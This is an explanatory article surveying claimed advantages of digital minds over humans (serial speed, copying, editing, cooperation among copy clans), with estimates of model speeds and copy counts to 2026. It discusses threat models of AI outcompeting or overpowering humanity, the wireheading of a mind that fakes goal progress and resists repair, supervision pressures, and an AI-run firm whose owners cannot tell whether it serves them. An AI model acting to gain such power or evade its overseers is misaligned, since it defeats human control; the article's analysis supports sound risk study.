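# Advantages of digital minds as reasons AI could outcompete humans

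## What the claimed advantages are and who listed them

A mind that runs as software might have practical advantages over a human brain. Its operators could move it to a faster computer, make thousands of copies, change how it works, or transfer a skill from one copy to another. Some writers on AI risk argue that such advantages could let AI systems outcompete humanity, or even take power from it, without being much cleverer than people. Kaj Sotala listed advantages of this kind in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012). The philosopher Nick Bostrom published another list in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage also available as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

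A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. It can be an AI that engineers built or an upload, a hypothetical software reproduction of a particular person's brain. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and a network's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves. A copy is one running instance of a model, and many copies can run from the same weights.

Serial speed is how fast one copy gets through steps that it must do one after another. Throughput is the total work that a set of computers does per second, across all copies. A thousand copies can read a thousand documents in the time one copy takes to read one, but they cannot finish a chain of reasoning any sooner if each step depends on the one before. Engineers count computing work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second.

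### Earlier versions of the idea

The argument from speed is older than either list. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and that this pace depended on the number of computer scientists. If artificial researchers doubled the size of that community, costs would halve every two years instead. Cheaper computing would then make more artificial researchers affordable, and they would shorten the halving time again. In his equations, the research community becomes infinitely large after a finite time, about eleven years at the rate of spending he assumed. He took this as a sign that the equations break down near that point, but he still thought hundredfold growth within those years was very likely. He also noticed that training the first very intelligent machine would cost a great deal and training the next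 one very little, because one machine can copy its memory to another.

Hanson (1994), an economist, focused on copying in *If Uploads Come First*. He imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and agrees to make copies of itself for as long as each copy can earn a living. Because the copies need no childhood or law school, their number rises and the wage falls towards the lowest that any such upload will accept. By then, a large share of all contract lawyers may be copies of one person. Hanson also noted that a family of copies has less diversity of thought, which could hurt it in trades that reward creativity.

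Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described groups of related uploads whose members accept deletion for the good of the group. Such a group could save an upload's state when it is most rested and alert, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task is done. It could also test a teaching method on thousands of copies and keep only the best results. Because each copy would start from the same saved state and run only briefly, its loyalties would have little time to change.

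### Sotala's four categories

Sotala, then at the University of Helsinki, gathered these ideas into a taxonomy. He defines an advantage as any factor that may lead digital minds to accumulate more "optimization power", or general ability to achieve their goals, than humans. Allies and resources contribute to that ability too, which is why many of his entries have little to do with intelligence.

The hardware advantages Sotala lists are greater serial power and greater parallel power with more memory. A mind that ran 10 per cent faster than a rival of equal skill would gain more than an extra month of thinking every year. Parallel power could let a mind follow more trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations in a decision, though it might not speed up thought. His evidence that this would make a mind more intelligent is indirect: brain size correlates with intelligence among rats,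 among humans and across species.

Sotala lists better algorithms, new mental modules and modifiable motivation under self-improvement. To show how much algorithms can matter, he cites a benchmark problem in production planning on which performance improved by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounts for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000. A mental module is a part of a mind that specialises in one kind of information, as human vision does. People see at once that an object is blue, whether the light is yellow or red. A digital mind with a comparable faculty for computer code might see at once that two differently written programs compute the same thing. A mind whose motivation was modified to remove boredom and burnout would outwork people. But a mind that can modify its motivation also risks what Sotala calls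 wireheading, in which it alters itself so that it seems to be reaching its goals when it is not, and may then no longer want to repair the fault.

Cooperation is the category with the most entries:

- Copyability: a person needs two or three decades to become productive, while a new copy needs only hardware to run on.
- Perfect cooperation: in large human groups each member is tempted to leave the work to others, but copies could share one goal and lack any self-interest.
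- Superior communication: minds with very similar concepts would misunderstand each other less, and they could exchange far more information at a time than people can by speech.
- Transfer of skills: once one mind had mastered a skill, it could pass the skill to the rest as a self-contained module.

### Human handicaps

The fourth category covers faults in human reasoning that a digital mind might not share. Many of them come from mental shortcuts that give wrong answers. People faced with a hard question tend to answer an easier one and treat the result as an answer to the original. For example, someone asked how much a company will have grown in five years may go by its past growth and overlook reasons that growth might stop. People can catch the error by thinking it through, but they do not do so automatically, whereas a digital mind might edit the shortcut. Sotala suspects that these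 faults come partly from the brain's limited computing power, because people with higher general intelligence are less prone to overconfidence and hindsight bias.

People also reason about God or an artificial intelligence as if it were a person, even after explicit instructions not to. Sotala argues that because success in life depended on guessing what other people believed and intended, humans probably evolved many specialised ways of doing so, which their ancestors never needed to apply to other kinds of mind. Even when predicting their own behaviour, calm people overestimate the self-control they will have when angry or aroused, so predictions about a far less familiar mind could fail badly.

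Sotala adds that digital minds and humans may misunderstand each other. An upload that has modified itself may no longer grasp how unmodified people behave, and an AI may start with no good model of people at all. He expects both sides to learn, but humans would be at a disadvantage if self-modification is easy, because digital minds could then change faster than people could revise their assumptions. A commenter on a later version of the list pointed out that an AI can also study an enormous record of human behaviour, while people have comparatively little evidence about AIs. This makes equal misunderstanding unlikely in the case of language models, which learn from human writing.

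The last handicap is that people hold some beliefs for their social benefit. Sotala reports a proposal by evolutionary psychologists that a person who expects to succeed wins allies more easily, whether or not the expectation is sound, and that much reasoning may consist of finding respectable reasons for a first emotional reaction. He concludes that if human reasoning favours popular or self-serving theories strongly enough, a mind without that bias could be immensely better at reaching true ones.

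How much any of this favours AI depends on how the AI is made. An upload starts with all the biases of the person it copies. Sotala's remark that an AI "might never have the biases" fits a system that engineers design from first principles, but a network trained on human writing can pick up human errors.

### Bostrom's list and his three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom lists five hardware advantages and five software advantages. The first hardware advantage is the speed of the computing elements, since transistors switch about ten million times as fast as neurons fire. The second is internal communication. Slow nerve signals limit how large a brain can grow and still work as a single unit, and faster electronic signals raise that limit enormously. The third is the number of elements, which can grow because a computer does not have to fit inside a skull. The fourth is storage capacity.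 Human working memory holds only four or five chunks of information, and a mind with room for more might grasp intuitively what people must work through slowly. The fifth combines reliability, lifespan and sensors.

On the software side, editability means developers can test changes to a program far more easily than changes to living tissue. Duplicability means a copy starts out knowing everything the original knew. Goal coordination would be easy for a "copy clan", Bostrom's term for a group of identical or nearly identical programs that share a goal. Memory sharing would let the clan's members learn from one another's experience. The last software advantage is new modules, modalities and algorithms. Seeing takes a massive amount of computation, but it feels easier than geometry because the brain has dedicated machinery for vision. An artificial mind could have similar machinery for engineering,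 programming or business strategy.

| Claimed advantage | Sotala | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Faster sequential thought | Serial power | Speed of elements |
| More computing at once | Parallel power and memory | Number of elements; storage |
| Faster signals within one mind | Omitted | Internal communication speed |
| Durability and extra senses | New senses only, under modules | Reliability, lifespan, sensors |
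| Changes to the mind's workings | Improved algorithms | Editability; new algorithms |
| Specialised faculties | New mental modules | New modules and modalities |
| Freedom from boredom and fatigue | Modifiable motivation | Fatigue only, under reliability |
| Copying | Copyability | Duplicability |
| Shared goals | Perfect cooperation | Goal coordination |
| Better communication between minds | Superior communication | No separate entry |
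| Passing on what one mind learns | Transfer of skills | Memory sharing |
| Freedom from human biases | Human handicaps | Omitted |

Bostrom also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind across many general domains. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. Each form suits different work. In the guide's example, a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. Bostrom nevertheless thinks any of the three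 could eventually develop the others, so in the long run all three could accomplish the same things.

Companies and governments are already collective intelligences of a sort, and Sotala considers the writer James Bach's objection that AI would make such organisations more powerful without making a qualitative difference. Sotala replies that an organisation can hire more people but cannot make them think faster or give them new mental modules. It also tends to lose efficiency as it grows, and small interest groups within it can divert it from its original goals.

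### The place of quality of thought

Neither list has an entry for simply thinking better. Bostrom had given the point more weight in a 2009 essay for Edge, writing that superior architectures and learning algorithms, though harder to predict, might matter more than processing power and memory. The omission came up again when LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, republished Sotala's wiki entry *AI advantages*, which condenses his 2012 paper and describes the advantages as factors that might favour AIs in a conflict with humans.

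A commenter asked where the list covered more useful concepts, more accurate predictions, better strategies and more creative ideas, and called this probably the most important advantage of all. Sotala answered that he had meant new mental modules to cover it, since an AI could design a module to help it think better in a particular domain. The commenter objected that one chess program can beat another that runs faster and examines more moves, because better intuitions guide its search. Sotala replied that good intuitions for search sounded like a good mental module for search. The commenter accepted the label but said that such a module need not be designed, since developers might train a neural network and find that it is qualitatively better than people. That reply describes modern AI more closely than Sotala's picture of a mind that designs its own parts, since the gains in language models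 have come largely from training.

The exchange matters because most of the other entries do not require superior thinking. An AI that reasoned only as well as a competent lawyer could still work faster than one, continue through the night and run as a hundred thousand copies. Another reader in the same discussion stressed that the cooperative advantages apply even to an AI "merely" at the human level, so what looked like one overwhelmingly powerful agent might be many ordinary ones in close coordination. A further comment argued that the advantages do not imply a sudden jump in what AI can do, only that weaker systems than expected can automate a given task. Copying and speed still only multiply the ability a mind already has, so running more copies of a program that cannot draft a sound contract would just produce more bad contracts.

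### The two conditions

Sotala says the advantages depend on how fast hardware improves and how easily minds can be modified. Processing power depends directly on hardware, and copying is of little use without machines to run the copies. Nobody knew in 2012 how much hardware a digital mind would need. The numerical estimates he cites range from 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s for an efficiently designed AI to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s for a detailed upload running at human speed. He also warns of a hardware overhang. If the software arrives late, computers may by then be far more powerful than it needs, which would give the first digital minds an unexpected surplus of computing power.

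Adding new modules, removing biases and transferring skills all depend on a digital mind being easy to modify, and parallel power, communication and perfect cooperation depend on it to varying degrees. If general intelligence follows from a compact theory, a digital mind could improve itself by understanding that theory. If general intelligence is a collection of special tricks, improvement might be slow, although a mind could still make progress by systematically testing variants of its own design. Doubts about how easily a mind can be improved apply much less to serial speed and copying, because engineers can move a program to a faster machine or duplicate it without understanding how it thinks.

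The advantages can become dangerous even if both conditions are met slowly. Sotala thought that debate had perhaps focused too much on the "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes dominant before people have time to react. He considered this a real possibility, and thought it prudent to plan for because it leaves the least time to prepare. But digital minds that developed over years or decades could also be dangerous. They might remain weak for a long time until a hardware or software breakthrough suddenly strengthened them, or rival coalitions might hold one another in check until something upset the balance.

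## Speed and number of copies

The same hardware can run many copies of a digital mind slowly or fewer copies quickly. A language model writes one token (a unit of text somewhat shorter than an average English word) at a time. For each token, the chips must read the model's weights from memory, but a single reading can serve hundreds of users at once. Serving users together increases the total output, but each user waits longer because every step involves more work. An estimate of how fast digital minds could think is therefore of little use without an estimate of how many would run at that speed.

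### Clock speeds and neurons

Bostrom's factor of ten million comes from comparing a neuron's peak rate of about 200 signals per second with a processor's two billion cycles per second. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave a more cautious estimate in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and explained it in an online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?* They suppose that a transistor can switch a billion times per second, that a fast neuron fires 100 times per second, and that a machine needs 1,000 switching steps, one after another, to do the work of one firing. On these assumptions, a machine could do the work of one million successive firings per second, and so think 10,000 times as fast as a person.

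Yudkowsky and Soares mean this as a lower bound on what physics permits. The thousand steps cover the passage of a signal but not the neuron's "decision" to send one, though they would be surprised if the decision took well over a thousand steps in a row. They also assume circuits that engineers have hard-wired for the job as far as possible, and nobody runs AI that way today.

Ege Erdil objected to this kind of comparison in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), arguing that a clock tick is not a unit of useful thought. His example is Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that ticks 1.41 billion times per second. Fetching data from the chip's nearest cache, a small store of fast memory, takes about 30 ticks, and fetching it from the next cache takes 200 to 350. With other delays, any matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes at least about 4.5 microseconds,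 or more than 6,000 ticks. A multiplication big enough to make good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds. A large language model has to do about 200 of these in sequence for each token, which takes 20 milliseconds, so it produces 50 tokens per second.

Erdil also estimated the brain's computing power at about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, roughly that of Nvidia's later H100 chip, which draws 700 watts compared with the brain's 20. He concluded that AI models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, and that comparing total arithmetic would be more sensible.

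The usual reply is that total arithmetic determines how much hardware a mind needs, while its minimum thinking time depends on serial depth, the number of steps that must wait for earlier steps. If each connection in the brain did twice as much arithmetic as expected, engineers could double the number of circuits and lose little time. A hardware engineer who answered Erdil considered an extreme case, in which every weight of a 175-billion-weight model has its own multiplier. This would take about 310,000 times as many multipliers as an H100 has, and the model might run one to two million times as fast as the brain. Erdil countered that signals would have to cross so much silicon that the speed of light would delay them. The engineer thought that optical links between many smaller chips would solve this, but added that nobody would build such a machine, since slower, shared hardware earns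 far more for the same silicon and power.

A less extreme design could still run a model much faster than Erdil's 50 tokens per second, which is the speed of one economical setup. In *How fast can we perform a forward pass?*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt calculated that spreading each multiplication across 500 to 2,000 A100 chips would cut its time to four or five microseconds, from Erdil's 100. A whole token would then take about 0.7 milliseconds, or some 1,400 tokens per second, while a person needs about 250 milliseconds to read a word. The calculation assumes a well-designed network between the chips.

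Others have defended the 10,000 figure by comparing power density, the power that a given volume of matter consumes. Silicon's is very roughly 10,000 times the brain's, and on this view the brain runs slowly because evolution had so little energy available. This is weak support, because power density doesn't measure how much thinking that energy produces. Erdil estimates that the H100 uses 35 times the brain's power for about the same arithmetic. The clock-speed argument gives good reason to think that the maximum speed of machine thought is far above human speed, but it does not predict how fast any particular system will be.

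In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025), Gwern lists many ways to move towards that ceiling, including terser reasoning, programming languages designed for models to write, smaller models trained to imitate large ones, and chips with one model's weights wired into them. He would not be surprised if a programming task that took 1.5 seconds on the fastest chips of the time came down to about 10 milliseconds. Nobody has combined all these methods, so his estimate is a guess.

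### How fast models run in 2026

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), Steinhardt estimated that AI models in 2030 would be about five times as fast as people, though anything from half to 20 times human speed would not be surprising. One of the replies to Erdil quoted this estimate. Steinhardt based human speed on a measurement of verbal thought at 380 words per minute, or about 500 tokens per minute. GPT-4 ran at almost exactly that rate in April 2023.

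The estimate assumes that the operator wants to maximize total output. Reducing throughput by a factor of *k* lets the operator raise serial speed by a factor of *k*<sup>2</sup>. With *k* = 5, a model that ran five times as fast as a person would run 125 times as fast as a person, but the chips would do a fifth as much work in total. The operator would have replaced every 125 copies with one that runs 25 times as fast.

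The square comes from how engineers divide up the multiplications. Suppose they divide the height and width of each chip's block of weights, and the number of inputs it handles at once, by *k*. The chip then has *k*<sup>3</sup> times less arithmetic to do, but it works only 1/*k* as efficiently because it spends more of its time moving data, so it finishes *k*<sup>2</sup> times sooner. This stops working once fixed delays of one or two microseconds per multiplication take up most of the time. On Steinhardt's A100 cluster, where a multiplication already takes only four or five microseconds, this method could increase speed at most a few-fold.

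By 2026 both halves of the forecast have nearly come true. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) spot-checks the speed of three leading models in ordinary service, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* (2026) gives the speed of a Chinese one. The figures for specialised hardware come from the chipmaker Cerebras, in *Why the AI Race Shifted to Speed* (2026) and in Joyce Er's *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026). The last column divides each speed by Steinhardt's human baseline.

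| Model | Date | Tokens per second | Multiple of human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 30–35 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 40–45 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May 2026 | 50–60 | 6–7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | August 2026 | 78 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips | August 2026 | up to 750 | 90 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on Cerebras chips | March 2026 | over 1,200 | over 140 |

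Cerebras benefits from reporting high speeds, and its figure of 750 tokens per second is a maximum. But Er compares it with speeds measured by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol runs 11 times as fast as Claude Fable 5 with no loss of quality. That would put Fable 5 at just under 70 tokens per second, similar to the other ordinary services.

Running a model faster costs more. According to Cerebras, Anthropic sold a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times as fast at six times the price. By Steinhardt's rule, that speedup should cut throughput by a factor of only about 1.6, so either the rule underestimates the loss or the price reflects what customers in a hurry will pay. The tradeoff between speed and throughput can also improve. Atharva Talpade reported in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (November 2026) that Cerebras processed five times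 as many tokens per megawatt at the same speed after it moved the reading of prompts to ordinary graphics chips and used its own chips only to generate output.

All these multiples depend on an uncertain estimate of human thinking speed. The figure of 380 words per minute counts the flashes of words in which people seem to think. Expanding those flashes into full sentences gives about 4,200 words per minute in the same research, or more than 90 tokens per second, which is faster than every ordinary service in the table. Steinhardt chose the lower number because it is close to human rates of reading and listening. He also noted that the comparison can overstate a model's speed, because its words are often padding, or understate it, because some of them are code or referenced argument that a person would take far longer to produce.

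Tokens per second also doesn't account for how many tokens a job takes or how long the model takes to start writing. A model that uses fewer tokens can finish before one that writes faster. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested coding agents in September, GPT-6 Astra used the fewest tokens. Epoch AI found that two versions of GPT-6 Sol took 15 to 17 seconds to produce their first token after a prompt of about 850,000 tokens, enough time for a typical service to write several hundred tokens.

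Measuring time per finished task avoids most of these problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in simulated timings, Astra takes about 40 minutes for a computer-use task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75, and that Astra scores better. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* lists GPT-6 Luna, on its low setting, among the fastest at 0.6 minutes per task. Astra's time is more than 60 times Luna's, and most of that difference must come from what the tasks involve.

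### Waiting for everything else

Few projects consist only of thinking. Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to predict the benefit of speeding up one part of a job, gives the effect on the whole. If thinking takes up a share *p* of a project's time and becomes *s* times as fast, then

total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Extremely fast thinking is worth having only when almost none of a project's time is spent waiting. If a 100-day project is half thinking and half waiting for experiments, making the thinking 100 times as fast shortens the project to 50.5 days, which is about twice as fast. Raising the factor to the 10,000 from the clock-speed argument saves less than another half-day. If thinking takes up 99 per cent of the time, a factor of 100 makes the project 50 times as fast, and a factor of 10,000 makes it 99 times as fast.

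Mathematics depends almost entirely on thinking, since a proof needs no laboratory, and so does much programming. A cell culture that takes a week to grow will take a week however fast the researcher thinks. More copies can help if there are enough laboratories to run many experiments side by side, but they cannot shorten a single experiment or plan the next one before they have its result.

Human supervision is another source of delay. Steinhardt guessed that a 2030 model would work for several human-equivalent days before it needed correcting. A person would have to check its work every few hours if it ran at five times human speed, and about every ten minutes at 125 times. The supervisor would soon be the slowest part of the system. An operator could remove this delay by supervising less, so this is one way speed creates pressure to hand over control.

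Amdahl's law describes how much sooner a project finishes when part of the work is sped up, but in a contest it may be enough to finish slightly ahead. Gwern gives the example of financial trading, where a firm that is faster by a nanosecond may win most of the trades. A robot hand with a high-speed camera can win every game of rock-paper-scissors by seeing the opponent's throw as it forms, even though it needs almost no intelligence. Reacting quickly to a network intrusion may resemble these cases, but building a factory does not.

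### From training compute to copies

Whoever trains a large model must already own or rent a great many chips, because training means running many copies of the model in parallel. Those chips become available once training ends. Holden Karnofsky used this fact in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, to estimate how many copies the first human-level AI could have. He assumed that training it would take 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP and that one copy working at human level would need 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s:

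10<sup>30</sup> FLOP ÷ 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computing power used for training could instead run about 300 million copies for a year each, equal to around 6 per cent of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. Karnofsky took both inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra that based its estimates partly on the human brain, and he chose values that fit human-level AI arriving around 2036. He used the result to argue that AI could overpower humanity without being cleverer than people.

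Steinhardt thought the figure somewhat high and would have put it closer to 18 million. A model trained with more compute is usually bigger and needs more compute to run, so he expected the number of copies to grow only with the square root of training compute. His own forecast for 2030 was a training run of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, enough for 1.8 million years of work at human speed.

Training runs have turned out far smaller than Karnofsky assumed. California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a ten-thousandth of his figure. With his estimate of the compute needed per copy, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would run one copy for 10<sup>12</sup> seconds, or about 32,000 copies for a year. That is the size of a large company's workforce, while his original figure was closer to the population of the United States.

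The compute needed per copy also needs checking, since 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s was a guess about brains. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model whose weights are public, uses 32 billion of its weights for each token, with one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 64 billion FLOP per token. At 35 tokens per second, which Epoch AI treats as about the slowest speed users will accept, a copy needs roughly 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s, and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would run 1.4 million copies for a year. This assumes that a leading model needs no more compute to run than Kimi, that reading prompts takes no compute, and that chips are as efficient at writing text as at training. All three assumptions inflate the number of copies. If a model needed ten times as much compute to run, the number would fall to 140,000.

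Training compute is also a poor guide to how many chips a company has, and becomes a worse one as training grows more efficient. A better method starts with the chips. Epoch AI modelled how many tokens all Nvidia Blackwell chips could produce. There were about 3.4 million of these chips at the end of 2025, and they made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI checked its model against real tests of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design as Kimi K2.6. If each request has a prompt of 8,000 tokens, the chips could produce 20 billion tokens per second. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, which long coding sessions can easily reach, they could produce only 500 million per second, because they must store and read a record of everything in the prompt.

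At 35 tokens per second per copy, this comes to between 14 million and 570 million copies worldwide. A company with 100,000 such chips could run about 17 million copies on short prompts, or about 420,000 on long ones. Agents that work for hours on one task resemble the long-prompt case, so the lower numbers are more relevant to most of the work that people worry about. A leading model would also cost more to run than Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI rated well behind GPT-5.5 and guessed was significantly smaller.

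These chips already have customers. Epoch AI estimates that capacity grows 3.4-fold a year while demand for tokens grows about tenfold, and it expects prices for the largest models to rise. Karnofsky imagined AI copies earning money and renting hardware for more copies. They could do so, but they would have to bid against everyone else who wants to run AI.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run millions of instances of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, though waiting for the physical world or for software to respond may slow them down. He says the number of instances matches the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027. To convey the danger, he asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses that takes ten cognitive actions for every one of ours.

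Steinhardt's baseline for human speed is 500 tokens per minute, so a million instances running ten times as fast would write about 83 million tokens per second. That is a sixth of what all the Blackwell chips of late 2025 could produce on long prompts, a large but not absurd share for one company. At 100 times human speed, the million instances would need 830 million tokens per second, more than those chips could supply, and running instances that fast would reduce the chips' total output further. The country of 50 million would need about 4 billion tokens per second at ten times human speed. If capacity keeps growing 3.4-fold a year, the world's chips of this kind could supply that on long prompts by late 2027, provided they did almost nothing else.

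## Editing, shared learning and cooperation among copies

Editing could raise a digital mind's underlying ability, which speed and copying only multiply. Sotala imagines a digital mind that reads its own source code and looks for parts to improve. In the simplest case, an AI finds a paper describing a faster version of an algorithm it uses and switches to it. It might also add a module for a new kind of problem, and a better module for designing modules would help with every later addition. An upload could remove the effects of boredom and fatigue from its brain state, and engineers might never build boredom into an AI.

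Some changes make further changes easier, a process called recursive self-improvement. An AI that gets better at recognising patterns may notice inefficiencies in itself, and correcting them frees computing time to find more. Even a mind that did not understand its own design could make thousands or millions of copies of itself, alter each one differently, test them at length and delete those that did not improve. The tests could also reveal whether a change had damaged the mind's original goals.

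### Editing a neural network

The program that runs a neural network is short, and the network's behaviour depends almost entirely on billions of weights that nobody wrote by hand. Developers change those weights mainly by further training, in which they supply examples or reward good results and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time. Nobody needs to know what any particular weight does, so the method is closer to the trial and error on copies that Sotala describes than to his example of a mind that reads its own code.

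Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a network do, and in late 2026 some of them became much more optimistic. Many researchers had believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, a small unit that responds to certain patterns and adds something to the network's calculation. The most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the concepts in most such mixtures are related. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately, and that about 7 per cent have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023, researchers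 on a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons by their most generous measure.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, so even a network that people can interpret may be hard to edit precisely.

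Knowing what each neuron does is also far from enough to understand how neurons work together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's inner workings, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

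AI already helps to produce better AI, mostly by assisting the people who train new models. Between August and October 2026, a team from the evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. As Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which matches 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2<sup>0.8</sup> ≈ 1.74).

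The estimate is fragile. Lorica notes that the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. With 1.4 instead of 2, the same conversion gives an AI-driven factor of only 1.3. METR also discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative.

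Editability benefits whoever controls the weights, which at present is the developer. A developer can put a model through thousands of staged situations, retrain it if it behaves badly, and restore an earlier version if the retraining makes things worse. No employer can do this with a human worker. Shulman proposed testing the loyalties of uploads in a similar way, through staged situations and direct inspection of their software. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that inspecting a model's neurons helps an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that have had further training. But most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who relied on such a method might wrongly think the edit had worked.

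### Pooling what copies learn

In the passage that AI Impacts republished, Bostrom imagines a billion copies of an AI program that synchronise their databases periodically, so that every copy knows everything any copy learned in the previous hour. He adds that this requires a standard format for memories. Machines of different designs could not easily swap complex ideas, and neither could the first uploads.

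During training, copies of a neural network already share what they learn. Developers divide the training data among the copies, and each copy calculates how the weights should change based on its share. The copies combine their results before the next step, so every copy learns from all the data. After deployment, however, a model's weights usually stay fixed, and what a copy learns on one job is lost when the job ends unless it is saved.

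The simplest way for a copy to share what it learns is to write notes that other copies can read. Developers can also use records of past work to train the next version of the model. In distillation, they train one model to imitate another, often to pass a large model's skill to a smaller and cheaper one. They can also train a small set of extra weights for one task and load it into any copy of the same network. These weights come close to Sotala's self-contained skill module, but Bostrom's caveat about formats applies because they don't work in a network with a different design.

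Notes alone could not give a billion copies a common memory. If each copy wrote only 100 tokens an hour, the pool would grow by 100 billion tokens an hour, almost 800,000 times the length of a 128,000-token prompt. A copy could search the pool, but it could not know everything in it. Training can put far more knowledge into the weights, but it takes time, and training on new material can damage older skills. Bostrom's hourly exchange would require continual learning, in which a model keeps changing its weights as it works without losing what it knew. Developers usually train a model, release it and then train a successor, which does not provide continual learning.

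*What fully automated firms will look like* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2025) describes what a company might do if all its workers and managers were AIs that could be copied, learn continually and do almost anything a person can. The company could copy its best engineer, or a whole team that has worked well together, for each of a thousand projects. Copies of the chief executive could review every change to the company's code and conduct every negotiation. A central model could send out specialised, distilled copies of itself and later absorb what they had learned, through written summaries, exchanges of internal representations or direct edits to its weights.

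Patel thinks the most profound difference between AI firms and human firms would be that AI firms can evolve. An AI firm could copy whatever made it successful, so good ways of working would spread as successful organisms do. A successful company today cannot reproduce itself this way because its culture and know-how belong to particular people.

He says he is only 25 per cent sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work, and he expects them to have limits. A very large firm's internal plans can drift from what customers want, so it still needs profits and losses to correct it. Copies of one chief executive would have no reason to work against each other, but shareholders would find it harder than ever to tell whether the AI running their company was serving their interests, because it would know almost everything about the company and they would know no more than they do now.

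Once AIs can do the jobs, the copying Patel describes requires little more than hardware. The merging is more speculative, because Shone and Dunlap's results on unlearning suggest that developers cannot yet reliably remove even one body of knowledge from a model.

### Free riding and copy clans

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups of self-interested people have trouble achieving even goals that they all share. Suppose any member of a 100-person group can give up 1 unit of value to produce 2 units, which the whole group shares equally. The contributor gets back only 0.02 and so loses 0.98, although the group gains 1. If everyone contributed, each member would gain 1. But a member who sat out while the other 99 contributed would gain 1.98, so selfish members leave the work to others and it doesn't get done.

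Human groups limit free riding with taxes, contracts and supervision, all of which cost something. Sometimes one member is large enough to pay for a shared benefit alone, as in Sotala's example of a big company that lobbies for its whole industry while smaller firms benefit without contributing. If a company received 60 per cent of the benefit in the example above, it would get back 1.2, a net gain of 0.2.

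A member of a copy clan would not need such a large share. If all 100 members care only about the group's total, each weighs the full benefit of 2 against the cost of 1 and contributes, so the clan needs no enforcement.

Shulman explains why uploads, which begin with human self-interest, might come to behave this way. Some people already think they would survive as long as a sufficiently similar mind did. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Other uploads might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for their country. Even an upload that cared only about its own future copies would want those copies to care about one another, because it would want each of them to do well.

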